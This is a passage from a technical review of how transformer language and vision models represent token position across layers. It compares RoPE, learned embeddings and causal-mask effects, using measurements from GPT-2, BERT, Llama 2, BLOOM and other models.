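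Coupling content and position can also help. Gu and colleagues compared several schemes on their task of judging the distance between two trigger words, and RoPE learned fastest and had the highest test accuracy. It also did well at counting trigger words regardless of position, performing close to models with no position scheme. The distance task requires a model to recognise particular words and relate them, whereas PoPE's task requires it to ignore the identity of the character it retrieves. RoPE also concentrated nearly all the positional processing in one head of the first layer, and disabling that head reduced accuracy by about 60 percent.

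Han and Ji's finding is compatible with Gopalakrishnan and colleagues'. RoPE allows content to shift the preferred distance, but the large model Han and Ji studied seems to make limited use of this. The two papers also use "separating position from content" in different senses. PoPE multiplies a content-dependent strength by a distance-dependent cosine at each frequency. A key that is strong at fast frequencies has a different distance curve from one that is strong at slow frequencies, so PoPE's scores need not be additive.

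### Additive scores and separable hidden states

Attention scores can be additive even when the hidden states aren't separable. ALiBi adds the same distance penalty to a score regardless of how the hidden states combine position and content. In Han and Ji's mechanism, the distance term comes from rotating an average key, and it would be present even if every positional component were zero. A rotary model can therefore have nearly additive scores without any positional curve in its hidden states.

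Separable hidden states don't guarantee additive scores either. Keys A and B contained only content, yet their scores depended on a combination of content and distance. In a model without rotation, position and content could occupy separate entries of the hidden state, and W could still connect them through the two mixed terms.

Additive scores in Llama are therefore weak evidence for or against a positional component in its hidden states. Researchers have to measure the hidden states directly to find out whether they contain one, and can test whether attention uses it by deleting it from the queries and keys.

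## How the positional component changes through the layers

GPT-2 and BERT add their positional embeddings once, before layer 1, so an attention head in layer 10 can use position only if that information remains after nine layers. Whether it does depends on the criterion, which could be that the positional component stays large relative to the rest of the hidden state, that its curve keeps the same shape, or that a probe can still recover a token's position.

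The relative norm of the positional component can fall without any loss of information about position. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 or −1 depending on position, and the second varies with content by about 1, so the relative norm is 1. If a later layer makes the second entry ten times as large, the relative norm falls to 0.1, but a probe can still read the position perfectly from the first entry.

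The relative norm can also be high when a probe cannot reliably identify a token's exact position. If 500 positions lie evenly along a line 100 units long, and content shifts each token along that line by about 1 unit, the relative norm is above 0.99. But neighbouring positions are only 0.2 units apart, so a probe could locate a token only to within about five positions.

### Relative size in GPT-2 and BERT

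Song and Zhong's relative norms for GPT-2 on web text stay near 1 through most of the layers and then fall. The table also shows two quantities calculated from them.

| | Layers 0–8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative norm | About 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.075 |
| Relative norm squared | About 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.006 |
| Upper limit on context variance along the main positional direction (position = 1) | Near 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 177 |

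The second row compares variances instead of sizes, and the last row connects size to readability. Along the main positional direction, the total variance is the positional variance plus the contextual variance, and it cannot exceed the largest variance in any direction. For a relative norm r, the contextual variance along this direction is therefore at most 1/r² − 1 times the positional variance. Up to layer 8, content hardly varies along this direction, so a probe should be able to read at least a rough position from it. At layer 12 the limit is so high that position might be unreadable, or the positional component might be small but still clear, as in the first example.

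The decline in relative norm from layer 9 to layer 11 could happen without GPT-2 removing any positional information. If the positional component stopped changing after layer 8, the hidden states would only have to double in size along their strongest direction by layer 11 to produce a relative norm of 0.48.

On code, the relative norm starts to fall at layer 4. GPT-2 adds the same positional embeddings to code and prose, so the difference must come from the content or from how the layers process it. A claim that position dominates up to a certain layer therefore applies to a particular kind of text and a particular model.

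In BERT, by contrast, the relative norm rises from 0.47 to 0.98 at layer 5 and ends at 0.60. The stable rank of its positional curve falls from 9.2 to about 2, as the strongest direction's share of the curve's squared size grows from about 11 percent to about half. BERT's positional component thus becomes simpler as it becomes more prominent. GPT-2's curve has much less room to simplify in this way because its stable rank is close to 2.

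### The final normalisation in GPT-2

The fall from 0.48 to 0.075 in GPT-2's last layer is much steeper than the earlier decline, and part of it may come from how the hidden states are stored. The widely used Hugging Face code for GPT-2 stores vectors directly from the residual stream for layers 0 to 11, but applies a final layer normalisation to the output of layer 12 before storing it. If Song and Zhong used this standard output, which seems very likely, their last value describes vectors that had been through this extra normalisation, unlike the other twelve.

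Normalisation can change the relative norm because it multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If position varies by 10 in one entry and context varies by 10 in another, the relative norm is 1. Learned weights of 0.1 and 1 would reduce the variation in position to 1 and leave the variation in context at 10, so the relative norm would drop to 0.1 without any change in the residual stream.

Recomputing the last value before the final normalisation would show how much of the fall is due to normalisation. GPT-2 makes its predictions from the normalised vector, so the existing value still shows that position contributes very little variation to the vector used for prediction, but not that layer 12 itself removed position. The values for layers 9 to 11 are better evidence of a gradual decline. BERT normalises the stream after every addition, so its layers do not have this mismatch.

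### Whether the residual stream simply carries position forward

A smooth positional curve at layer 8 of GPT-2 might be nothing more than the input embeddings, still present in the residual stream.

Song and Zhong report that hidden states become about 11 times as long after one layer and 110 times as long by the last layer, and that they become nearly perpendicular to the hidden states at layer 0. They conclude that the residual connection alone cannot account for the positional structure in later layers.

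These measurements are of the full hidden states, though, and are compatible with an unchanged positional component. Consider a token whose layer-0 vector is (1, 1, 0), with position in the first entry and content in the second. If layer 1 adds (0, 0, 15.5) to every token, the vector becomes about 11 times as long, and its cosine with the original is 0.09, an angle of about 85 degrees. But the addition is the same for every token, so it goes entirely into the global mean and leaves the positional component unchanged.

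The near-perpendicular angle also provides little information beyond the growth in length. If the layers' outputs are perpendicular to the original vector and adding them makes the vector g times as long, the cosine between the result and the original is 1/g. A 110-fold increase would therefore give a cosine of 0.009 even if the original vector were still fully present in the result.

A direct test would apply the decomposition to each layer's output. Averaging a sum gives the sum of the averages, so before the final normalisation GPT-2's positional component after layer L is exactly

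pos_L(t) = pos_0(t) + Σ_ℓ [a_ℓ(t) + f_ℓ(t)]

where the sum runs over layers 1 to L, and a_ℓ(t) and f_ℓ(t) are the positional components of the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer ℓ. If the residual stream only carried position forward, the bracketed terms would be close to zero. If the layers rebuilt or strengthened position, these terms would be large and would often point in the same direction as pos_0(t). They could also cancel it, which would show active removal.

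The relative norm provides indirect evidence because it leaves out the global mean. If GPT-2's centred hidden states grow along their strongest direction between layers 0 and 8, the positional component must also grow to keep the ratio near 1, and merely carrying the embeddings forward could not produce that growth. The growth in full length doesn't show whether the centred hidden states grow, because full length includes the global mean.

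The results for BERT are stronger evidence for Song and Zhong's conclusion. The relative norm of its positional component doubles in five layers, while the component's stable rank falls sharply. A fixed set of vectors carried through the network would keep the same stable rank, so BERT's layers must reshape the component, either by adding to it or through the learned weights in their normalisation steps.

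### Positional artefacts in BERT and RoBERTa

Positional embeddings can also leave a trace in the hidden states that doesn't distinguish one position from another. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) examined 10,000 sentences from a dataset of film reviews and 10,000 from a dataset of Quora questions. In BERT, entry 557 was the smallest of the 768 entries in 96.6 percent of the hidden states after the input layer. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with a similar design, had two such outliers. Entry 588 was the largest in every hidden state, and entry 77 was the smallest in 88 percent.

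These outliers also appear in the positional embeddings. Entry 557 is the smallest entry in BERT's embedding for position 1, but it is not an outlier at other positions. After the first layer normalisation, it is an outlier for every token. In RoBERTa, entry 588 is already the largest entry in 99.8 percent of the positional embeddings from the fourth position on. The learned weights or offsets of layer normalisation are unusually large for these entries. Luo and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation therefore produces the outliers in all tokens, and that the residual connections then carry them to later layers.

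In Song and Zhong's decomposition, most of this effect would count as part of the global mean, because the outliers have nearly the same value in every hidden state. If Luo and colleagues are right, an entry that originally marked BERT's first position becomes a constant shared by all positions, so it carries little information about where a token is.

The outliers can also make comparisons of raw hidden states misleading. In RoBERTa, the average cosine between the hidden states of random words was above 0.5 after the first layer. When Luo and colleagues set the outliers to zero, the vectors' directions were spread much more evenly. Song and Zhong's comparison with layer 0 also uses full hidden states, so a few large shared entries could dominate it, although Luo and colleagues did not test GPT-2.

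To link the outliers to position, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each token's position from its hidden state, then multiplied each probe weight by the corresponding hidden-state entry. The outliers contributed most to the prediction. However, the probe had no constant term, and an entry with nearly the same large value in every hidden state can serve as one. It would then contribute heavily to the prediction without carrying any information about position.

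Luo and colleagues obtained better evidence by training RoBERTa from scratch with and without positional embeddings. An outlier appeared only in the model that had them, this time in entry 81. But the model without them had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3 for the other, so it may have lacked the outlier because it had learned so little. The experiment shows that the outliers depend on positional embeddings in some way, but the outliers don't necessarily encode position.

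### Probes for exact position

Luo and colleagues' probe chose among 300 positions. In both BERT and RoBERTa, it was almost perfectly accurate in the lowest three layers and became less accurate in higher layers, though its accuracy fell less in RoBERTa than in BERT.

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, found a similar decline in BERT with a different test. They used newspaper sentences of 10 to 30 tokens and trained a separate linear classifier for each position from 2 to 9. Each classifier scored every token in a sentence and picked the one with the highest score. The classifiers were nearly perfect at layers 1 to 3, but from layer 4 onwards, accuracy dropped sharply as the target position increased. Accuracy was always lower than with the input embeddings that included position, but higher than with the same embeddings without it, so some positional information remained at every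 layer.

Lin and colleagues conclude that BERT discards much of its positional information between layers 3 and 4, possibly in favour of grammatical structure. Over the same layers, classifiers became better at finding the main auxiliary verb in sentences where a relative clause contained another auxiliary.

Yet BERT's relative norm peaks at 0.98 in layer 5, after the probes have begun to fail. At that value, the variance from context along the main positional direction can be at most 4 percent of the variance from position. The positional component can be this large while the probes predict exact positions poorly if the component mainly encodes rough position over a long text, as its falling stable rank suggests.

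Song and Zhong used sequences of 512 tokens, whereas Lin and colleagues tested only the first nine positions. Over 512 positions, a cosine wave with a single half-cycle changes by about 0.0014 between positions 2 and 9, out of a total range of 2. A wave with nine half-cycles changes by about 0.11, or 80 times as much. If the slow waves come to dominate BERT's positional curve, the curve can grow overall while the differences between the first few tokens become harder to detect.

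Lin and colleagues' classifier may also exaggerate the loss, because it picks the token with the highest linear score. If positions lay on a perfectly straight line, that score would rise or fall steadily along it, so the classifier could find the first or last token but never the fifth, even without noise. It can find every token only if the positions lie on a curve that bends enough for each to be the farthest point in some direction. Accuracy could therefore fall because the curve has straightened. Training a linear model to predict the position as a number would help distinguish this from a real loss of information.

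Lin and colleagues offer another reason why later positions are harder to identify. Sentences tend to begin with a few types of word, so words are a better clue to position 2 than to position 9. This could explain part of the difference in accuracy between positions, but it would not by itself explain why accuracy falls at layer 4.

### Compression to two dimensions in DINOv2

An image model shows the same change from exact to rough position more clearly. Fel and colleagues processed a million images with DINOv2, which divides each image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches. At every layer, they compared the weights of their position classifier with the average hidden state at each patch position. The weights and the averages had similar stable ranks, so the averages also fall to about two dimensions.

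The classifier could identify a patch's exact position up to layer 8, after which its accuracy collapsed. The positional vectors for the patches eventually formed a smooth two-dimensional sheet. Fel and colleagues compare this to a change from a separate code for each place to one coordinate for the row and another for the column. The low rank alone does not explain the collapse, because two precise coordinates are enough to identify all 256 patches. The coordinates must also have become too noisy, relative to the spacing between patches, for a linear classifier to separate neighbours.

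By then, position is no longer the main source of variation within an image. When Fel and colleagues applied PCA to the patches of individual images, position corresponded roughly to the third to fifth components. After they removed the positional directions from the hidden states, the remaining patterns still varied smoothly and followed the outlines of objects.

Position may still have helped create those patterns. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) studied 14 vision transformers in *Geometry without Position?* and concluded that positional embeddings causally affect the spatial structure of the hidden states. Position can influence which patches exchange information in early layers, and the results can remain after the positional component has shrunk, so removing position from the last layer does not undo its earlier effects.

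### Why the last layers might drop position

A common explanation for GPT-2's late decline is that a model doesn't need position to predict the next token. The way GPT-2 computes its predictions makes this plausible for the final hidden state. GPT-2 scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that hidden state with the token's embedding. A leftover positional component therefore adds

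e_vᵀ pos(t)

to the score of token v, where e_v is the token's embedding. This amount is the same in every text. At position 300, for example, it would always favour the same words, which would help only if those words really were more common at position 300. The component would be harmless if it added the same amount to every token's score, because softmax ignores such a change. Otherwise, training has a reason to shrink it.

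The last layer also differs from the others because no attention step follows it. Heads in layer 12 can use position to decide where to attend, but no later head can use the position information in that layer's output. This explanation works less well for the decline at layer 9, which three more layers of attention follow. Growth in the contextual remainder may be a simpler explanation there.

In the most relevant comparison, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*) trained the same six-layer architecture on the same data for three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words, and encoding sentences for translation. For many occurrences of the same word, they found the five other occurrences with the closest hidden states and measured how far away those were in position. If position strongly affects a hidden state, its closest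 neighbours should come from similar positions in their sentences.

In the two language models, the neighbours' positions became less similar through the layers. The translation encoder lost much less positional information, and a plot of its last layer still showed the occurrences of "it" roughly in order of position. The models had the same architecture, data and initial weights, so the training task must have caused the difference.

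This supports the idea that models keep position for as long as it is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. A translation encoder passes its last hidden states to a decoder, which processes them with further attention steps, so in that respect its last layer resembles a middle layer of GPT-2. Voita and colleagues' test also depends on how large the positional component is relative to the rest of the hidden state. If other information grew, a hidden state's neighbours could become less similar in position even if a probe could still recover the position.

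The claim that prediction does not need position is reasonable only for absolute position in the final hidden state. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) reports that a masked language model without positional information can match one with learned position embeddings when only one token is missing, but that the task increasingly requires position as more tokens are missing. Haviv and colleagues showed, by shuffling the preceding words, that GPT-2-style models need word order too. A model can use order in its early layers to identify a verb's subject and object, and then need only the result to choose the next word.

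Even this narrower version is hard to reconcile with BERT, which also learns by predicting words but whose positional component still has a relative norm of 0.60 at the last layer. This is possibly because BERT passes the last hidden state through another small network before scoring the words, which could remove the positional component. Measuring the component after that network would make the comparison with GPT-2 fairer.

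The positional component does not always decline with depth. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) found that, in a model with rotary position embeddings, the hidden states of the same token at different positions became more distinct with each layer.

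## Whether rotary models show the same curve

Llama 2 and BLOOM add no position vector to their hidden states, so any positional curve in these models has to come from the layers themselves. Song and Zhong measured both models in the same way as GPT-2 and BERT, again leaving out the first token. Their tables have 13 columns for each model, numbered 0 to 12:

| Model | Text | Relative norm, column 0 | Columns 1–11 | Column 12 | Stable rank, column 0 | Columns 1–11 | Column 12 |
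|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Web pages | 0.038 | 0.146–0.154 | 0.148 | 52.2 | 1.00–1.05 | 1.44 |
| Llama 2 | Wikipedia | 0.034 | 0.060–0.076 | 0.191 | 24.7 | 1.00–1.26 | 1.30 |
| Llama 2 | Code | 0.029 | 0.221–0.227 | 0.183 | 24.9 | 1.00–1.03 | 1.17 |
| BLOOM | Web pages | 0.012 | 0.138–0.575 | 0.589 | 8.3 | 1.01–1.34 | 1.00 |
| BLOOM | Wikipedia | 0.013 | 0.149–0.494 | 0.491 | 8.4 | 1.01–1.43 | 1.00 |
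| BLOOM | Code | 0.013 | 0.123–0.385 | 0.181 | 8.4 | 1.02–1.29 | 1.00 |

The tables have thirteen columns, labeled "Layer 0" to "Layer 12". These cover every layer of GPT-2 and BERT, but BLOOM has 24 layers and Llama 2 has 32. For those two models, the columns could show the first 12 layers or a selection from the whole depth.

The columns more likely show a selection of layers from across the network, at least for Llama 2. On Wikipedia text, Llama 2's relative norm barely changes for eleven columns and then jumps from 0.076 to 0.191 in the last one. The jump would be natural at the end of the network, where the standard code normalises the vectors before storing them, as it does for GPT-2. The code does not do this at layer 12 of 32. Song and Zhong's remark that final-layer hidden states typically have no significant positional component is evidence against a selection, because it fits neither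 model's last column. But it doesn't fit BERT either, whose last layer has relative norms of 0.47 to 0.63. If the columns are evenly spaced, BLOOM's represent every second layer and Llama 2's roughly every third.

### A noise floor at layer 0

Under both readings, column 0 describes the token embeddings before any positional information has entered. *Short Data, Long Context* confirms this for a rotary model by repeating the same text 64 times and showing that the embeddings and the queries before rotation are identical in every repetition. Column 0 therefore shows what the averaging method returns when there is almost no positional information to find.

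Song and Zhong do not report a noise floor, but we can calculate one from their published figures. With 6,400 texts, the sampling error is about 1/√6,400, or 0.0125, so pure noise should give a relative norm about that large or somewhat larger. BLOOM's relative norms at layer 0 are 0.012 and 0.013, so its "positional component" there is almost certainly sampling noise.

Llama 2's values of 0.029 to 0.038 are higher but also compatible with noise. The relative norm uses the strongest direction, and when there are many directions, one of them will look strong by chance. If Llama 2's token embeddings varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, the floor for 511 positions would be about

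(1 + √(4,096/511)) / 80 ≈ 0.048

The real embeddings vary less evenly than that, so we would expect a value between 0.0125 and 0.048. A smaller sample would raise the floor too. Song and Zhong guarantee only a million tokens for each dataset, which is about 2,000 sequences and would give a floor of at least 0.023. Slightly uneven token frequencies could also contribute.

Although position is missing at layer 0, ScreeNOT estimates 6 to 8 directions there in both models, only slightly fewer than the 8 to 11 in the later columns. Noise can look low-rank because the errors in the averages vary most along the same directions as the content. If token embeddings vary ten times as much along seven directions as along the others, so will the errors, and those seven directions will stand out. A low rank estimate, even in a space of 4,096 dimensions, is therefore not evidence of positional structure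 by itself.

### The size of the component

After layer 0, both models have a positional component that noise can't easily explain. Its relative norm is at least 0.12 in BLOOM and 0.06 in Llama 2, or roughly ten and five times the minimum floor.

The positional component is small in Llama 2. On web pages, its relative norm is about 0.15 in Llama 2, while in GPT-2 it stays near 1 through layer 8. Squaring these values to compare variances gives about 2 percent for Llama 2 and almost 100 percent for GPT-2. Llama 2's squared value is about 5 percent on code and well under 1 percent on Wikipedia. BLOOM lies between the two models, with a maximum relative norm of 0.59, or 35 percent when squared.

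The relative norm also changes differently with depth in the two models. On web pages, BLOOM's rises to 0.34, falls to 0.26, then rises to 0.59, so the layers seem to keep reshaping the component. Llama 2's reaches its full size by column 1 and stays flat, although the rest of the hidden state changes substantially over the same layers.

### One dominant direction

A stable rank that rounds to 1.00 means that at least 99.5 percent of the positional components' squared size lies along a single direction. This is consistent with the rank estimates of 8 to 11. If one singular value is 100 and nine others are each 2, ten directions may stand out from the noise, but the stable rank is 1.004.

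Two different arrangements of positions could produce a stable rank near 1. The positions could be spaced along a line, or a few could lie far from all the others. For example, if one position has a component of length 100 and the other 510 have components of length 0.2 in unrelated directions, the stable rank is 1.002, even though those 510 positions show no order.

Extreme vectors of this kind are common in language models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that if the first token's hidden state has a large enough norm, the matrix of all hidden states in a text is close to rank one. Song and Zhong leave out the first token, so this explanation works for Llama 2 only if another token's hidden state is also extreme.

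### Massive activations at the first full stop

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies massive activations, which are hidden-state entries with magnitudes above 100 and roughly a thousand or more times the median. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the median magnitude is 0.2 and the largest is 2,622. Massive activations occur there in only two of the 4,096 entries, numbers 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Leaving out the first token therefore removes only some of them. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, so leaving it out removes them all.

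Many tokenizers put a special start token before the text, but this makes no difference here. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B, this token has the massive activation that the first word would otherwise have, while the first full stop still has its own.

The first full stop comes at a different position in each text, yet it can still produce a positional component. Suppose it falls at position 20 in 4 percent of texts and almost never at position 300. The massive activation is nearly the same vector v every time, so the average at position 20 contains about 0.04v and the average at position 300 contains almost none of it. With p(t) for the share of texts whose first full stop or line break is at position t, and p̄ for the average of p(t) over positions,

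pos(t) ≈ [p(t) − p̄] v

All these vectors lie along v, so their stable rank is close to 1 whatever the distribution of full stops.

The same reasoning gives the relative norm. If massive activations account for most of the variation in the hidden states' strongest direction, and nearly every text has one such token, then for T positions

relative norm ≈ √(Σ p(t)² − 1/T)

This depends only on where the full stops and line breaks fall, not on the layer. Sun and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through the model and found that the massive activations appear suddenly at layer 2 and remain nearly constant until layer 30. As this predicts, Llama 2's relative norm rises once and then stays flat. This also supports the view that the 13 columns span the whole network, because a column for layer 1 would come before the massive activations and should look different.

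The sizes are plausible for two of the three kinds of text. A relative norm of 0.15 would result if the first full stop or line break were equally likely to fall at any of about 40 positions. The 0.22 measured on code corresponds to about 20 positions, which makes sense because lines of code are short. The 0.06 on Wikipedia would require about 180, which seems too many for ordinary articles, so the explanation may be incomplete.

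This explanation combines measurements from two papers, neither of which tests it. A direct test would set entries 1415 and 2533 to zero in every hidden state before averaging. Another test could use Llama 2 13B, where massive activations occur only at the first token. If massive activations cause the dominant direction in the 7B model, the 13B model should have a stable rank well above 1 once the first token is left out.

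If the explanation is right, the relative norm of 0.15 mostly reflects punctuation, and any curve through the remaining tokens is much smaller. A rough estimate of its size can start from the four largest entries that Sun and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B, which are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first two have almost the same ratio as the last two, so the last two probably belong to the full stop, which gives v a length of about 930. The positional components would then have a typical length of about 6, given 511 positions and a relative norm of 0.15. At a stable rank of 1.01, all other directions together have a tenth of that length, or 0.6. An ordinary hidden state with a median entry of 0.2 has a length of about 20, so the rest of the positional component would be about 3 percent as long. Sampling noise alone would contribute more than 1 percent.

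The massive activations are essential to the model. When Sun and colleagues set the four in Llama 2 7B to zero at layer 2, perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity, but setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. They work as constants that the model stores at convenient tokens, so they carry little information about other tokens' positions. They could also contribute to the high cosines between position and content in Llama 2, since variation in a context mean along v would overlap with almost every positional component.

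A full stop whose position varies from text to text can't easily explain BLOOM's last columns, where the stable rank is 1.00 and the relative norm on web pages is 0.59. By the same formula, about 59 percent of texts would need their extreme token at exactly the same position. An extreme vector at one fixed position or a steady trend along one direction would fit these values better.

### Smoothness and the spiral

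A dominant direction also makes it harder to test for smoothness. The Gram matrix uses positional components scaled to length 1. If they all lie along v, those at early positions, where first full stops are common, have a cosine of 1 with each other and −1 with the later ones. When the first tenth of positions point one way and the rest point the opposite way, the ten lowest frequencies account for about 92 percent of the matrix's squared size, despite the abrupt jump between the two groups. A high low-frequency share in Llama 2 could therefore reflect either two blocks of positions or a smooth curve.

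Song and Zhong also plot the top two principal components for BLOOM and Llama 2, and describe only BERT's shape as more complex. The plots can exaggerate any spiral in Llama 2, because plotting software usually stretches each axis to fill the frame. At a stable rank of 1.01, the second component is at most a tenth as large as the first, so the curve would look nearly straight if both axes had the same scale.

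The evidence for a curve is better in BLOOM. In most of its columns, the strongest direction accounts for roughly 70 to 85 percent of the squared size, which leaves room for a visible second dimension. In a visual check, Song and Zhong gave BLOOM random tokens and found a similar low-rank spiral. Unlike GPT-2, BLOOM has no stored position vectors, so its layers must produce the pattern even when the text has no meaning. However, this doesn't rule out the other ways PCA can turn gradual change into a spiral.

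### A tail and a cloud in LLaMA-7B

Ning and colleagues compared GPT-2 with LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama 2, on books published before 1919. They scaled the hidden states to length 1 and averaged them over texts and middle layers, which left one vector per position. They reduced these vectors to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs of components.

In GPT-2, every pair showed a clear pattern across positions. This agrees with Song and Zhong's finding that GPT-2's curve extends over about ten directions or more. (The paper names the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, but it numbers the layers 0 to 11, as in the smallest GPT-2.)

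Ning and colleagues' plots for LLaMA-7B looked different, with no sign of a spiral through the whole text. When the plots included the leading components, the earliest positions formed a long tail that ran into a dense cloud of later ones. With only the later components, the tail disappeared and the positions formed a fairly uniform cloud. The researchers suggest that the positional pattern in LLaMA-7B has few dimensions.

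Scaling the vectors to length 1 stops a few long ones from dominating, so size alone does not explain the tail. The tail could still reflect unusual directions at the first full stops, if LLaMA-7B has massive activations there as Llama 2 does.

The cloud is weaker evidence that later positions lack order. Ning and colleagues averaged over only 64 texts for LLaMA-7B. Song and Zhong used 6,400, which makes the sampling error ten times smaller, so they could detect a curve that noise would hide in the 64-text average. Averaging over layers could also blur a curve whose direction changes with depth.

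Ning and colleagues caution that the plots can't show what causes the pattern. It could come from RoPE, from attention outputs becoming more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows, or from both.

Rotary models can form clear spirals for other kinds of position. Gemma 3 4B has one for character position within a line, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar helix at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the Llama helix, two components rotate as the character count rises from 1 to 150, and a third increases almost steadily. RoPE therefore does not prevent a model from building such a curve, and averaging can find one when it is there.

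### Newer rotary models

Recent work on rotary models mostly measures how well a probe or an attention score reveals position, and pays less attention to the shape of the averages. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares versions of NeoBERT, a BERT-style model, that differ in how they receive position. A probe predicted each token's position as a fraction of a 512-token sequence. The table shows R², the share of the variance in position that the probe explained:

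| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Absolute position | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The rotary version of NeoBERT encodes absolute position poorly at every layer. But NeoBERT has no causal mask, so we can't infer from these results how much position a model like Llama encodes.

Ruscio and colleagues studied causal models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. They first predicted each head's attention from the distance between two tokens, with a separate free value for every distance. They then added the tokens' absolute positions and measured how much more of the variance this explained. The largest gain for a single head was 5 percentage points in Llama, 11 in Qwen and 24 in Mistral. In Llama, the average gain was about 1 point on both Wikipedia text and random tokens, so the gain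 there doesn't depend on meaningful content.

Almost all of this effect comes from the start of the text. It is strongest for the first five query positions, falls to about a quarter of that strength for the next seven, and halves again for positions 12 to 24. Beyond the first 25 tokens, the average contribution is small. Ruscio and colleagues measured attention, so they can't rule out a weak curve in the hidden states at later positions, but their results resemble LLaMA-7B's early tail more than GPT-2's curve through the whole text.

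## Where a rotary model's positional component comes from

A rotary model's token embeddings contain no position, and for a given query and key, its attention scores depend only on the distance between them. Absolute position enters through the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself and the five-hundredth attend to five hundred tokens. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mask can produce position-dependent patterns in attention scores even in a model with no learned parameters. But the averaging method finds a positional component only if the number of visible tokens changes the average hidden state, which it doesn't always do.

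### From the causal mask to different averages

Dong and colleagues work this out for one attention head in the first layer. The head's output at position t is a weighted average of the values at positions 1 to t. Suppose all t weights are equal, and that the values at every position have the same average v̄ over many texts. The average output is then

(1/t) × (v̄ + v̄ + … + v̄) = v̄

at every position, so the output has no positional component. The weights don't even have to be equal. They always sum to 1, so any weights that ignore the content of the tokens give the same result.

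The averages differ once the head prefers some values to others. Suppose each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a 1 gets three times the attention weight of a 0. The first token must take its own value, so its average output is 0.5. At position 2, the four equally likely pairs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. They give outputs of 0, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, with an average of 0.625. The average keeps rising with position:

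| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.671 | 0.73 | 0.748 | 0.75 |

Early positions differ clearly from each other, while later ones converge. Positions 100 and 101 differ by about 0.00002, which is too small to detect even with 6,400 texts.

Dong and colleagues show that a rotary head can have such a preference if it uses a slowly rotating pair of entries. They also found the predicted pattern in trained models. They trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 50 billion tokens with several position schemes. After one layer of the rotary variant, the positional vectors of roughly the first four tokens stood apart in a PCA plot, and the rest lay close together. Three larger rotary models, Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, showed the same pattern.

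The assumption that values have the same average at every position fails if the tokenizer puts the same start token before every text. If a head attends equally to all positions up to t, its output at position t contains 1/t of the start token's value, which is 10 percent at position 10 and 1 percent at position 100. The output therefore has a positional component even though the head's attention doesn't favor any position.

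Equal attention also leaves a positional signal in the variance of its outputs. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* derives that in an untrained model with random inputs, the variance of the attention output at position t is proportional to 1/t. The lowest layer of a trained model showed the same decline, but higher layers did not follow it. This signal does not appear when the attention output is averaged over texts, but the feed-forward step can convert it into a difference in averages. If an entry follows a bell curve centered on zero, setting its negative values to zero leaves an average of about 0.4 times its standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1/√t, the average would be 0.40 at position 1, 0.20 at position 4 and 0.04 at position 100. A preference among values is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a positional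 component after a full layer.

Llama models seem to use something like this to recognise the first token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the start token from several of them and measured the length of the first attention layer's output vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, this length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. Within two layers, the feed-forward steps turned the first token's hidden state into a very long vector that pointed in almost the same direction in every text.

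The feed-forward steps probably don't detect length alone. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average lengths at the first two tokens were 1.04 and 1.03, a difference that variation between tokens could easily hide. Peng and colleagues also point to direction, because the first token's output comes from a single value vector and so keeps any direction the values share more reliably than a mixture does.

### How later positions become distinct

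In Dong and colleagues' TinyLlama variants, only the first few positions have distinct positional vectors after one layer, but by layer 7 the vectors differ throughout the text. They propose that the initial tokens act as anchors. Once those tokens have unusual hidden states, a later token's average hidden state depends on how much attention it pays to them, which changes with position.

An attention sink could carry this signal far into the text. If the first token's exponentiated score is 99 times that of any other token, it receives 50 percent of the attention at position 100, 33 percent at position 200 and 17 percent at position 500. With equal attention, its share would fall only from 1 percent to 0.5 percent between positions 100 and 200. The shrinking share roughly indicates how many tokens have come so far.

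Dong and colleagues also studied models in which each token can attend only to the nearest 512 tokens. They counted a positional vector as distinct if its cosine similarity to one from far into the text was below 0.99. The number of distinct vectors grew by about 512 with each layer, which matches the distance attention can carry positional information in one layer.

Depth also strengthens the influence of the first token. If each of three tokens attends equally to itself and the tokens before it, a third of the last token's output comes from the first token after one layer. After two layers, the share is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or 61 percent, because the intermediate tokens also carry information from the first. After three layers, it is 79 percent. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this share approaches 100 percent with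 depth in a network made only of attention layers. The effect should be weaker in a real transformer, where residual connections keep each token's own vector in the sum. In their analysis of rotary models, the decay of attention with distance partly offsets the first token's growing influence.

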